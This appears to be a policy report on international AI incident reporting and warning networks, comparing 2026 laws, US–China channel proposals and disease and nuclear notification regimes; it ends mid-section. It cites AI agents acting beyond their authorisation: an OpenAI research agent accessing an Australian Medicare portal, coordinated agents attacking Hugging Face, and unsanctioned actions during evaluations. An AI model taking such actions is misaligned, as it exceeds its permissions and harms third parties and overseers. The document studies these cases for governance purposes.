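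Schwab and colleagues have 105 records on serious-incident reporting. Of these, 27 are provisions that require or recommend some reporting, and 78 are confirmed absences. The team tested each of 101 documents from 20 jurisdictions, so most of the absences are probably documents that cover AI but don't mention reporting. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have no reporting duty, and France and Germany have only the EU's.

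The team checked each of the 27 provisions for a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Only three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in the EU's AI Act, and the third is a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report problems with their own use of generative AI. Outside the EU, the team found no binding reporting duty in force for companies that provide AI models or systems. India has guidelines that set a six-hour deadline for reporting through its existing channel for cyber incidents.

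The second survey, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), covers both the United States and China. The Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of Renmin University of China and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project, but the writing group came from Chinese institutions, and the contributors included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. So some of the people involved were assessing their own country's rules, or rules that apply to their employers.

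The researchers used public information up to 31 August 2026 to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries. They combined the answers into 22 indicators, each graded on a five-point scale, and treated the top two grades as "relatively stable arrangements". Six countries reached that level for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and seven reached it for warning other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises.

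Both figures may be too high. The World Internet Conference counts EU law separately for France, Germany and Italy, so three of the six countries could be there because of the same law. The evidence for the cross-border warning indicator includes membership of cyber-emergency networks, which may never have handled an AI incident. On the other hand, the researchers recorded "no" whenever they found no public evidence, so they would have missed any confidential arrangement between governments.

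The two surveys have 13 countries in common, so their samples are not independent. But they use different methods and come from teams with different interests, and both find that incident reporting is among the least developed parts of AI governance. In the Chinese-led survey, twice as many countries had stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies as for telling each other about risks.

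### Waiting for harm

A law that requires a report only after serious harm cannot support early warning, because someone has already been harmed by the time the duty to report begins. The deadline is then counted from the day the company learns of the incident. Anthropic did not learn of its earliest break-in of 2026 for about three months, and no deadline in any of these laws would have started during that time.

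Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report a near miss in any of their 20 jurisdictions. That finding is less firm than their others, because their coding rules left out duties triggered only by near misses. They did find voluntary guidelines from South Korea's financial supervisor under which financial companies report an AI incident that "may occur" if it could threaten the wider system. GovAI recommends that lawmakers in the EU and the American states extend their reporting duties to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use.

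The main difficulty is volume, because a duty to report every near miss could overwhelm a small office. Schwab and colleagues cite 19 cases in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people during ten evaluation runs at the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic had 141,006 test runs to review in July 2026, though the two kinds of run are not comparable.

The EU Code keeps the number of reports down by letting the developer filter them. It defines near misses, but the developer needs to act on one only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the event has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Even then, the AI Office may learn of the event through an updated safety document rather than an incident report. The decision therefore rests with the developer, which has the most to lose from reporting.

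### Harm with several causes

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, January 2026), published before the Omnibus, criticises the European Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73 for assuming that a single AI system causes each incident. As counterexamples, it cites pricing programs in Germany's fuel market, whose reactions to each other raised prices without any agreement between the sellers, and the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when trading programs helped wipe nearly a trillion dollars off share values within minutes.

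In a hypothetical case, one company's agent buys electricity for factories while another company's agent balances the regional grid. Each agent responds sensibly to the other, but their responses grow until a city loses power. Both companies check their logs and find that their own agent worked as designed. Each could honestly conclude that the other's agent caused the blackout, so neither would report it.

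The AI Act already covers harm that a system causes "indirectly", so a regulator that knew of the connection could arguably demand reports from both companies. But a provider's duty to report depends on what it finds about its own system, and neither company can see the other's logs. Broader wording would not solve this unless somebody also compared the reports. Schwab and colleagues found no body responsible for combining reports from different providers in any jurisdiction they studied.

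Fernández Ashman and colleagues argue that the draft guidelines also don't clearly cover incidents made up of many small steps. Their example is a cyberattack Anthropic described in November 2025, in which a state-linked group divided the work it gave Claude into tasks that each looked harmless. They also want a confidential reporting route for whistleblowers, researchers and users, since people outside the companies may be the only ones to notice that the steps are connected.

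The evidence for this criticism is uneven. The fuel and trading programs were not like current AI agents. The closest example with language models comes from simulations in which models sharing a fishery, pasture or water supply used it up faster through their interactions. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents, but they all ran at OpenAI, so one company could have reported the whole event. The hard case, in which agents from several developers cause serious harm together, is still mostly a prediction.

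Open-weight models create a different gap, because there may be no company able to report an incident. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to New York's new rules, describes a June 2026 experiment at the University of Toronto. It showed that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it moves between devices. The developer of such a model would not see the attack, and laws such as SB 53 apply only to far larger models. Reports would have to come from the victims, few of whom have any duty to mention AI.

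### No duty to warn abroad

Even a company that meets every deadline can leave other countries unwarned. In the hospital case, the agent took 30 hours to get from Lyon to Montreal. If the attack counted as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the EU Code would give the model's developer two days to send its first report. The report could arrive on time, 18 hours after the agent had entered the Montreal hospital. No French or EU official would then have a legal duty to tell the Canadian government. If the attack had started in Montreal, Canadian officials might have had no report to pass on, because Canada is one of the eight jurisdictions without any reporting duty.

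The laws do not stop an authority from warning another country, apart from any confidentiality rules, and officials who know each other may well do so. But the laws do not require a warning either, so foreign victims depend on the developer for one, as Australia did in the Medicare case. Schwab and colleagues found only two provisions on reporting serious AI incidents in Australia, and neither binds a company like OpenAI.

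## Which cross-border networks have been proposed or agreed?

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, and some leading AI companies share safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The other designs are mostly proposals. They range from a communication line between two governments to a worldwide registry, and they differ mainly in who should belong and whether the network needs a new institution.

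### The US–China channel

The agreement came out of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. Besides the channel, the two official texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which started before the channel did. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue as part of the trade talks, and they had already held one session when China's commerce ministry described the arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

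The two governments haven't settled on a name for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", but it kept "AI" in its own text. The name hardly matters in practice, but officials also have to agree on what counts as an incident, which neither text defines.

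In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment in command. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list these topics, and that Bessent spoke of each government reporting incidents involving its own models.

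That last condition could leave out many cases. If criminals in a third country run an attack with a Chinese open-weight model, China would presumably be the one to notify, but its government and the model's developer might know nothing about the attack.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out in September that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. As of 17 November, EconoTimes found no public explanation of which incidents would qualify, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

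The Hugging Face incident shows how that could happen. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese platform instead, Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of agents attacking together from American servers. OpenAI took nine days to discover that the agents were its own, so during that time the US government would have had nothing to send. If the Chinese government had asked, the US government could only have replied that it didn't know. That answer would still have been useful, because a government behind an attack would be less likely to offer help in tracing it.

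It isn't publicly known whether the dialogue's November session took place or whether the channel has opened. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent later said that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA did not find this in any written statement from the talks. The leaders' discussion of AI at a summit also doesn't show that the officials who would run a channel held a working session.

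Attaching the dialogue to the trade talks helps because those negotiators meet often and have their leaders' attention, but it also exposes the dialogue to trade disputes. The trade truce expires in January 2027, and Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology days before the Shenzhen meeting.

Earlier hotlines between the United States and China failed for political reasons. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, recall that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on a separate line between the defence ministries need 48 hours' notice. China left that line unused in 2022, when the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the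 United States. In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This agreement suggests that neither is satisfied with the existing lines.

### Two designs for a US–China mechanism

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has published two designs for such a mechanism. The more ambitious one comes from Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces meet to discuss safety at sea. They conclude from such precedents that talks survive when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something useful out of them. Their dialogue would have four functions:

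1. agree on definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents;
2. exchange information routinely about risks, incidents and domestic rules;
3. set up procedures for notifying each other of an incident;
4. consult after an incident and review what happened.

The order makes sense because each function depends on the one before it. Without a definition, for example, an official in Beijing could not tell whether to report an AI agent that entered a foreign website but damaged nothing. A coordinating group would run the dialogue, with subgroups for technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists. Existing defence channels would deal with military AI in the physical world, which might include a drone that strays towards the other side's ship.

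Karson and Koh had earlier described a narrower, provisional design that covers only notification and information sharing. They define an AI incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response, which is far stricter than the OECD's definition. The Medicare access would probably not qualify, because officials rated its impact as low. Grok's images would probably not qualify either, unless the two governments counted harm to dignity. A strict definition would keep the channel free for emergencies, but months could pass without a message. Karson and Koh therefore want regular non-emergency exchanges, so that the staff on both sides know each other and the equipment works.

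The channel would carry technical facts and impose no obligations. Clearly hostile acts by a state would go through other mechanisms. This rule may be hard to apply in time, because investigators often don't know at first who is responsible. Hugging Face published its account of the July attack without knowing whose agents had carried it out. A workable version of the rule would let either side send the technical facts at once and move the case elsewhere if evidence of a state attack emerged later.

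Karson and Koh suggest one possible arrangement, in which the US State Department would lead for the United States, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with frontier developers. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political disputes often disrupt military contacts first. Civilians also lead the actual dialogue, but a finance minister and a vice premier for trade would need technical staff to judge whether a report about a stolen model is credible.

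Karson and Koh disagree with Paul Triolo, who thinks each government first needs a domestic system that makes its AI companies report incidents. They accept that domestic reporting is weak in both countries and that this could cause confusion, but they would start on the channel now because negotiating it will take time and risks are growing quickly. Their argument is stronger for incidents that are discovered without a developer's report. The channel would be useful from the first day if a Chinese hospital found an American model attacking its network, but if only the American developer noticed the attack, in its own logs, the channel might not help until a law required the developer to report it.

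They also address the worry that China would demand concessions for taking part, as it has in earlier arrangements. They think the best protection is for both sides to fear the same risks, so that neither can treat the channel as a favour to the other. There is some evidence of a shift towards shared concern. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Anthropic's Mythos model caused concern in both capitals. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, is more cautious. He says cooperation might start with non-sensitive technical information, but distrust could still slow it.

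### Networks of institutes and companies

An article in Just Security proposes a rapid-response network that would connect the AI safety institutes of the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, India and Canada, and would add China. Members would be bound to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours. The existing International Network of AI Safety Institutes would host the new network. The article does not list Australia as a member.

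The deadline applies to the institutes, which can only pass on what they know. In the Medicare case, the American institute would have had no deadline to meet until someone told it about the access, which OpenAI had documented by 12 August.

For that earlier step, a design called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) requires a confidential report within four business days. Counted from 12 August, the report would have been due on 18 August. If an institute had then taken the full 48 hours to pass it on, Australia would have heard by 20 August, three weeks earlier than it did. Four business days would be far too long for an attack as fast as the invented one on the Lyon hospital.

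Unlike these proposals, the Frontier Model Forum already exists. It grew out of the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made at the White House in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced models. Competitors can act quickly on such information, as the customers of a shared testing firm could have done if they had been warned about its open internet connection. But an industry forum reaches its members first, so victims that are not AI companies, such as Services Australia, would still need another source of warnings.

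A proposal in Foreign Policy magazine would also include compute providers, the companies that rent out the chips that models run on. They could be useful members because they can directly cut off a customer's computing power, which government hotlines and safety institutes can't.

### Global bodies

In 2023 researchers including Geoff Mulgan and Thomas Malone proposed a Global AI Observatory, loosely modelled on the UN's climate panel. It would keep a standardised database of incidents and a register of important AI systems, and publish an annual report. In October 2026 about 400 scientists signed a letter asking for an incident registry and for containment standards, which are rules for keeping AI systems within their intended limits.

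An observatory or a registry mainly helps people learn from past incidents, but it could also support a warning network. Members could use the shared record of past cases to work out which early signs came before serious harm.

The World Internet Conference's 2026 report comes closer to describing a working network. It recommends specialist contact points in different countries, common fields for incident reports, criteria for escalation and deadlines for responding, without specifying a number of hours. Members would also share near misses, agree on which information stays confidential and rehearse emergencies together. The report covers only civilian uses of AI. The network would begin with pilot projects in areas such as AI agents, fraud and critical systems, and would connect existing national rules and procedures instead of replacing them.

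The table compares the designs that are specific enough to set side by side.

| Design | Members | What they share | Speed | Host | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel (agreed) | Two governments | Serious incidents involving their own models | "Swiftly", with no published deadline | A dialogue within the trade talks; operator not announced | None announced |
| Godek and Elmgren (proposed) | The United States and China | Definitions, risk information, notifications and reviews | Regular meetings, with procedures for urgent notices | Coordinating group and subgroups | Consultation |
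| Karson and Koh (proposed) | The United States and China, perhaps more later | Technical facts about urgent incidents | Faster than existing hotlines | Foreign ministries with technical agencies | None; voluntary |
| Just Security (proposed) | Seven safety institutes, plus China | Data on harms that cross borders | 24 to 48 hours | Existing network of institutes | Binding duty to share; separate agreements add a duty to respond |
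| World Internet Conference (proposed) | Open to many countries and organisations | Incidents, near misses and lessons from exercises | Deadlines still to be set | Existing rules and forums, including the UN | No enforcement body |
| Global AI Observatory (proposed) | Worldwide | Incident database and register of systems | Annual report | New body | Advisory |

### A small club or everyone

Karson and Koh want two members because the United States and China lead in frontier AI, and because every extra member adds costs and another political agenda. They leave room for more members later. Secrecy is another reason to stay small. Suppose that each government that receives a sensitive message has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $k$ recipients leaks it is

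$$P(\text{leak}) = 1 - 0.99^{k}$$

If each recipient had a hypothetical 1 percent chance of leaking a message, the chance of a leak would be about 7 percent in a network of eight members, where seven receive the message, and about 85 percent if all 193 UN members belonged. Whatever the actual rate, the risk grows with membership. A leak could do real damage if the message describes an unfixed software flaw.

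The main argument for wide membership is that models also harm people outside the countries that build them. Australia is not part of the US–China channel, and people in many countries appeared in Grok's images. A network limited to developers' home countries would be good at exchanging technical details but poor at reaching victims.

Wide membership also makes separate bilateral agreements impractical, though they can work for a small group. If every pair of members needed its own agreement, $n$ members would need $n(n-1)/2$ agreements, or 28 for the eight members in the Just Security proposal and 18,528 for the whole UN. With a common body, each member needs only one connection.

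Members of a larger network would also disagree more about what counts as harm. Just Security acknowledges that free-speech protections make it hard for the United States to regulate content, so its proposal asks each country to respond only within its domestic capabilities. That makes joining easier, but a member could receive a warning, do very little and still comply with the rules.

A network could avoid part of this dispute by sending different messages to different members. In the hospital case, Canadian hospitals would need the name of the vulnerable software and instructions for disconnecting it, but not an explanation of how the agent found the flaw. Every country at risk could receive this short warning, while the few governments and companies able to analyse the agent received its logs. Even the warning would give attackers a hint, so the network would have to weigh how many hospitals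 it could protect against how many new attackers it might alert.

### A new body or existing channels

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2026 that the world urgently needs something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. An article in Just Security shares the goal but argues that the world can't wait for such an agency, because countries took about a decade to create the nuclear one. It proposes starting with agreements that governments could activate within months and building an agency on them later. This may take longer than the article suggests, because it also calls for the commitments to be binding, and governments usually take longer to accept binding commitments than voluntary ones.

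Existing channels cover some AI incidents. Members of the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, run a network of contact points that police can reach at any hour. Canada and France are both members, so their police could use it for the attack that criminals ordered on the Lyon hospital. It would fit the Medicare access less well, because OpenAI's agent was working on a research task and nobody had told it to break in. The network also serves only treaty members, and only for law enforcement.

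Karson and Koh say that the existing US–China hotlines are slow and exposed to political disputes, and that they lack both agreed procedures for an AI incident and people who understand AI. A new phone line would not fix most of these problems. The two governments would need to name experts, agree on a form and practise using it, all of which they could do within existing ministries.

The choice therefore depends on which function is missing. A contact point staffed at night would have noticed OpenAI's email to Australia, and setting one up requires no new institution. Existing institutes are much less able to find out what a company hasn't reported. A network meant to do that needs legal powers, whether an existing body or a new one holds them.

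### Objections in Washington and China's position

President Trump objects to global AI rules because he thinks they would hold back a technology in which the United States leads. In Shenzhen, VOA reports, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI and said Washington would not accept rules that destroy its potential. He also said AI has "some bad elements" and needs watching. Before the September summit, he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

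Xi's public statements differ from that description. In Washington he said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, and proposed that they work together to guard against its misuse. In Shenzhen he again called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In both statements he set out aims but did not specify which incidents China would report or how soon.

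*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that Trump called fears about AI's threat to humanity a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while Chinese state-backed media dismissed warnings from Anthropic's chief executive as fearmongering meant to help the United States. Officials who share these suspicions may read an incident notification as an attempt to make them slow down. Technical evidence that the recipient can check for itself, such as the address of an attacking server, would be harder to dismiss than a general warning.

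Trump's objection is strong against a network that would tell companies what they may build or give a foreign body authority over them. It is much weaker against a duty to warn, which leaves a developer free to train and sell its models. His government has accepted that distinction, since it rejected global regulation and agreed to the incident channel in the same autumn. A voluntary arrangement like the one Karson and Koh describe would fit the public positions of both governments. The binding commitments in Just Security's proposal would require Washington to accept something it has so far refused even at home, where no federal law yet requires an AI company to report an incident.

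## What do the warning systems for disease and nuclear accidents show?

Almost every government has accepted a legal duty to warn others about dangerous outbreaks, and many have accepted a similar duty for nuclear accidents. These duties work best when a government has already noticed the danger and has little to lose by reporting it, and they have worked badly when either condition was missing.

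### How the health regulations work

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, adopted the current International Health Regulations in 2005, two years after the SARS epidemic. The amended text is in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). Under the regulations, a warning passes from a local clinic to a national contact point, then to WHO, and then to other countries.

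Each state names a contact point that WHO can reach at all times, and confirms its details every year. The contact point must also pass information to the rest of its government. Britain's is part of the UK Health Security Agency. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005* (2025) gives a 24-hour telephone number and email address, and tells people with urgent news to phone first and then write. OpenAI's message about the Medicare portal would not have sat unread in an inbox if Australia had had a similar office for AI incidents and OpenAI had phoned it.

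Local health services report unusual illness or deaths upwards, and the national authorities must be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours. Annex 2 of the regulations tells them how. A state must always notify WHO of even one case of smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, SARS, or human influenza of a new subtype. For every other event that might concern other countries, including one with an unknown cause, officials answer four questions:

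1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the four questions is yes, the state must notify WHO. States always apply the questions to some diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, because these have spread quickly before.

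An event can be reportable before it has done much harm. Suppose three people in one town have pneumonia that no laboratory can identify, and one of them has just returned from abroad. All three are recovering, so the effect may not be serious yet, but the country would have to report the illness because it is unusual and could spread. California's SB 53, by contrast, in most cases requires a report only after death, injury or a catastrophe.

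A state has 48 hours to assess an event and then 24 hours to notify WHO, so WHO might not hear until three days after the news reached the capital. In the invented case, the AI agent that attacked the Lyon hospital needed only 30 hours to enter the one in Montreal. In Britain, the contact point also needs the health ministry's approval before it notifies WHO. That may catch mistakes, but it also lets the ministry delay bad news.

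WHO can use news reports, rumours and messages from doctors without waiting for a government to report. PAHO's *Event Surveillance* describes how WHO's office for the Americas screens such information and then asks the national contact point about it. The state must reply within 24 hours and give whatever information it has. If it refuses WHO's offer of help and the danger is great enough, WHO should tell other countries what it knows. States must also tell WHO within 24 hours if they find evidence of a risk abroad, such as an infected traveller or contaminated goods arriving at their border.

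The regulations count the state's own account as "verification", and WHO cannot send investigators into a country that does not want them. WHO may also keep a source confidential only where it can justify doing so. An employee who wanted to report a hidden AI incident would probably need a firmer promise of confidentiality.

WHO's Director-General then decides whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern, the formal international alarm. The affected state has 48 hours to agree with the Director-General, but it cannot veto the decision. The recommendations that follow are not binding.

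### The amendments of 2025

Amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. They add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that meets four conditions. The disease must be spreading widely, overwhelming health systems, causing substantial social or economic disruption, and requiring rapid international action across whole governments. For each of the first three conditions, a high risk is enough. The amendments also tell states to apply the four questions used to decide whether to notify the World Health Organization to clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause, a description that fits the first COVID-19 cases.

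Each state must now also have a national authority to coordinate how the rules are carried out at home, since a contact point that only sends messages can't make other ministries act. A new committee of member states will discuss how well countries follow the regulations but can't punish violations. Governments rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" for events below the level of an emergency.

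Eleven states rejected the 2025 amendments, among them the United States, Canada and Germany. Seven said they did so because they needed parliamentary approval, so some may join later. Until then, countries have different duties in the same outbreak. An AI network that updated its rules as often as the technology changes could have this problem much more often.

### How quickly countries detect and report outbreaks

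The best long-term evidence comes from *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*. Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016) took 347 outbreaks from WHO's public reports and looked for the dates when each one began, was discovered, and became public. The median time from the start of an outbreak was 20 days to its discovery, 32 days to the first public news of it, and 49 days to WHO's own report.

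Outbreak discovery became 5.5 percent faster each year on average, and public reporting became 2.5 percent faster. Before 2007, an average of 2.5 outbreaks a year went undiscovered for more than 102 days, and afterwards none did.

The regulations may explain little of the improvement. Kluberg and colleagues compared outbreaks before and after June 2007, when the regulations took effect, and found faster discovery but no statistically significant change in the time to a public report. When they repeated the comparison with other dividing dates, the improvement in discovery was largest for 2005, two years before the regulations applied. Fear after SARS, better laboratories and the spread of the internet could all have contributed. The sample also contains only outbreaks that WHO eventually published, so it can't show how many outbreaks were missed.

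Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues (2012) compared official and unofficial outbreak reports in *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* and found that governments had become quicker to tell the public. More recent figures from Africa are mixed. From 2017 to 2019, the median time to detect an outbreak fell from 14 days to 4, but the median time to notify rose from 1 day to 4, according to *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region*.

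Health officials now often measure themselves against the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to complete the first response. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* applied it to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The countries met the detection target in 54 percent of the events and the notification target in 71 percent. The slowest detection took 157 days and the slowest notification took 24. Most of the AI incidents of 2026 had a similar pattern.

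*Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* reports that officials in Liberia detected 97 of 134 events within seven days in 2024 and the first half of 2025. Thailand did better over the same period, meeting the detection target in 85 percent of the events for which it had the dates and the notification target in 73 percent, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*. Only half of the events with complete dates met all three targets, and more than 40 percent of the country's 1,435 events lacked complete dates. An AI network would have even less complete data at first, because nobody routinely records when an AI incident began.

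WHO's right to ask questions has produced a lot of information. PAHO (2022) counts 7,321 events in WHO's system from 2001 to 2020, 68 percent of which WHO and national authorities confirmed. But states often reply late. In 2019 they answered 88 percent of requests within 24 hours in Europe, but only 43 percent in the Americas (PAHO 2020). The same report notes that there is no effective means of enforcing the regulations. At the 2026 World Health Assembly, Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, was still asking WHO to publish more about which requests went unanswered after 24 hours and why.

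### Ebola and COVID-19

The West African Ebola epidemic probably began with a child in Guinea in December 2013. Laboratories identified the virus in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August. The epidemic caused more than 28,600 cases and 11,325 deaths, according to Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026). Both detection and escalation were slow, so it is hard to say how many lives a quicker alarm alone would have saved.

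The two delays are easier to tell apart in the 2026 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. On 5 May, WHO heard of an unknown illness that had killed four health workers within four days, according to its *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). A laboratory identified a rare species of Ebola virus on 15 May. Two days later, the Director-General declared an emergency, but not a pandemic emergency. WHO (2026) notes that he was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening the expert committee.

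By then, the epidemic was already large. Think Global Health counts 246 suspected cases and 65 deaths at the announcement, about five times as many cases as West Africa had at the same stage. The first patient known to WHO fell ill on 24 April, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that the first infection came around 1 April, and it may have been earlier. *Flawed tests and funerals allowed Ebola to spread undetected in Congo*, a Reuters report published in Dawn, says that a local laboratory had tests for the wrong strain and that staff had stored or shipped samples badly. Meanwhile, the virus had reached Uganda's capital.

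The epidemic grew very large despite a fast declaration. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November. Late detection is only one cause, since armed conflict has kept health workers out of some areas, and critics also blame cuts in American aid.

A laboratory used the wrong test, which detected only one strain of Ebola, and the negative result gave it less reason to worry. An AI company that monitors its agents only for known kinds of misbehaviour could be falsely reassured in the same way.

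COVID-19 shows why unofficial sources matter. The first known patients fell ill in December 2019. On 31 December, WHO staff found a public notice from Wuhan's health authorities about a cluster of pneumonia, and an online outbreak-reporting service also circulated the news. WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January 2020, and the government replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, a week after its expert committee failed to agree on whether to declare one.

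The late reply caused a delay of about a day, and the disagreement over whether to declare an emergency added a week. By then, the virus had already spread for several weeks without any international warning. WHO's right to ask questions helped only after someone in Wuhan had published information about the outbreak.

### The price of honesty

A country that reports an outbreak may lose tourists, flights and export orders within days. In November 2021, scientists in southern Africa identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and South Africa quickly announced it. Britain, the United States and EU countries soon restricted travel from the region. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for good science. Later tests found the variant in Dutch samples taken before the announcement, so it had already reached Europe when the restrictions began.

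The regulations are meant to limit these losses. They require states to avoid unnecessary interference with travel and trade, and WHO does not normally share a notification with other countries until certain conditions apply, such as confirmed international spread or the declaration of an emergency. This confidentiality makes it safer for a state to report early, but it can also leave neighbouring countries uninformed while they still have time to prepare.

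However, states can go beyond WHO's recommendations and impose their own restrictions. Under the fourth question of Annex 2, if officials think other countries will restrict trade, that counts as a reason to notify WHO, but it is also their main reason to stay silent.

It is difficult to measure how many reports this fear prevents, since an outbreak that a government hides successfully doesn't appear in the data. Kluberg and colleagues mention willingness to expose an outbreak as one factor in when the public hears about it. They found that discovery improved more than public reporting, which is consistent with reluctance, but slow laboratories or cautious officials could also explain it.

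### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

On 28 April 1986, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden measured unusually high radiation. The source was the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl, which had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after the Swedes asked about it, and did not give foreign experts a full account until late August.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. They could move so quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already existed. It had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member.

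The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires a state to report an accident only if it has caused, or may cause, a radioactive release across borders that could matter for another country's radiological safety. The state must notify the IAEA and must also notify the affected states, either directly or through the IAEA. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania would probably not have required notification, because it released very little radiation. Other countries still learned a lot from it about training operators, so a rule limited to cross-border harm can miss events that others need to learn from.

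The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, in a copy from the Bulgarian nuclear regulator (BNRA), covers reactors wherever they are, as well as fuel plants, radioactive waste and transport. A state has to report the time, place and nature of the accident, the facility involved, the known or assumed cause, and how the accident may develop. It also has to report on the release, the weather and the measures taken to protect people. It has to provide only the data it has at the time, so it can't use an unfinished investigation as a reason to wait. States must notify "forthwith", but the convention doesn't set a deadline in hours.

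The duty to report does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons. Article 3 lets states report them voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers announced that they would. The exemption probably made the convention acceptable to those governments. Governments may want the same exemption for military AI, but AI accidents would be harder to classify, because civilian and military offices can run the same model.

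The IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced a severity scale in 1990, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, or INES. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is about ten times as severe as the one below. Three Mile Island was a 5 and Chernobyl a 7, so the scale puts Chernobyl at roughly

$$10^{7-5} = 100$$

times the severity. An event that harms nobody can still reach level 3 if it disables enough of a plant's safety layers. This lets regulators treat a near miss as more than a curiosity.

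INES was designed to explain events to the public, and it works poorly as an alarm. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan first rated it at level 4, then at 5, and didn't raise the rating to 7 until a month after the accident. Neighbouring countries would have lost time if they had waited for the final rating. An AI network that relied on the OECD's severity scale for AI incidents could have the same problem, because officials often don't know the full harm when they have to decide whether to issue a warning.

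### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that forms in nuclear fuel. The amounts were too small to endanger people in Europe. The stations found hardly any of the other substances that a damaged reactor would release, so scientists suspected a plant that processes used fuel. Wind calculations pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia has such a plant at Mayak.

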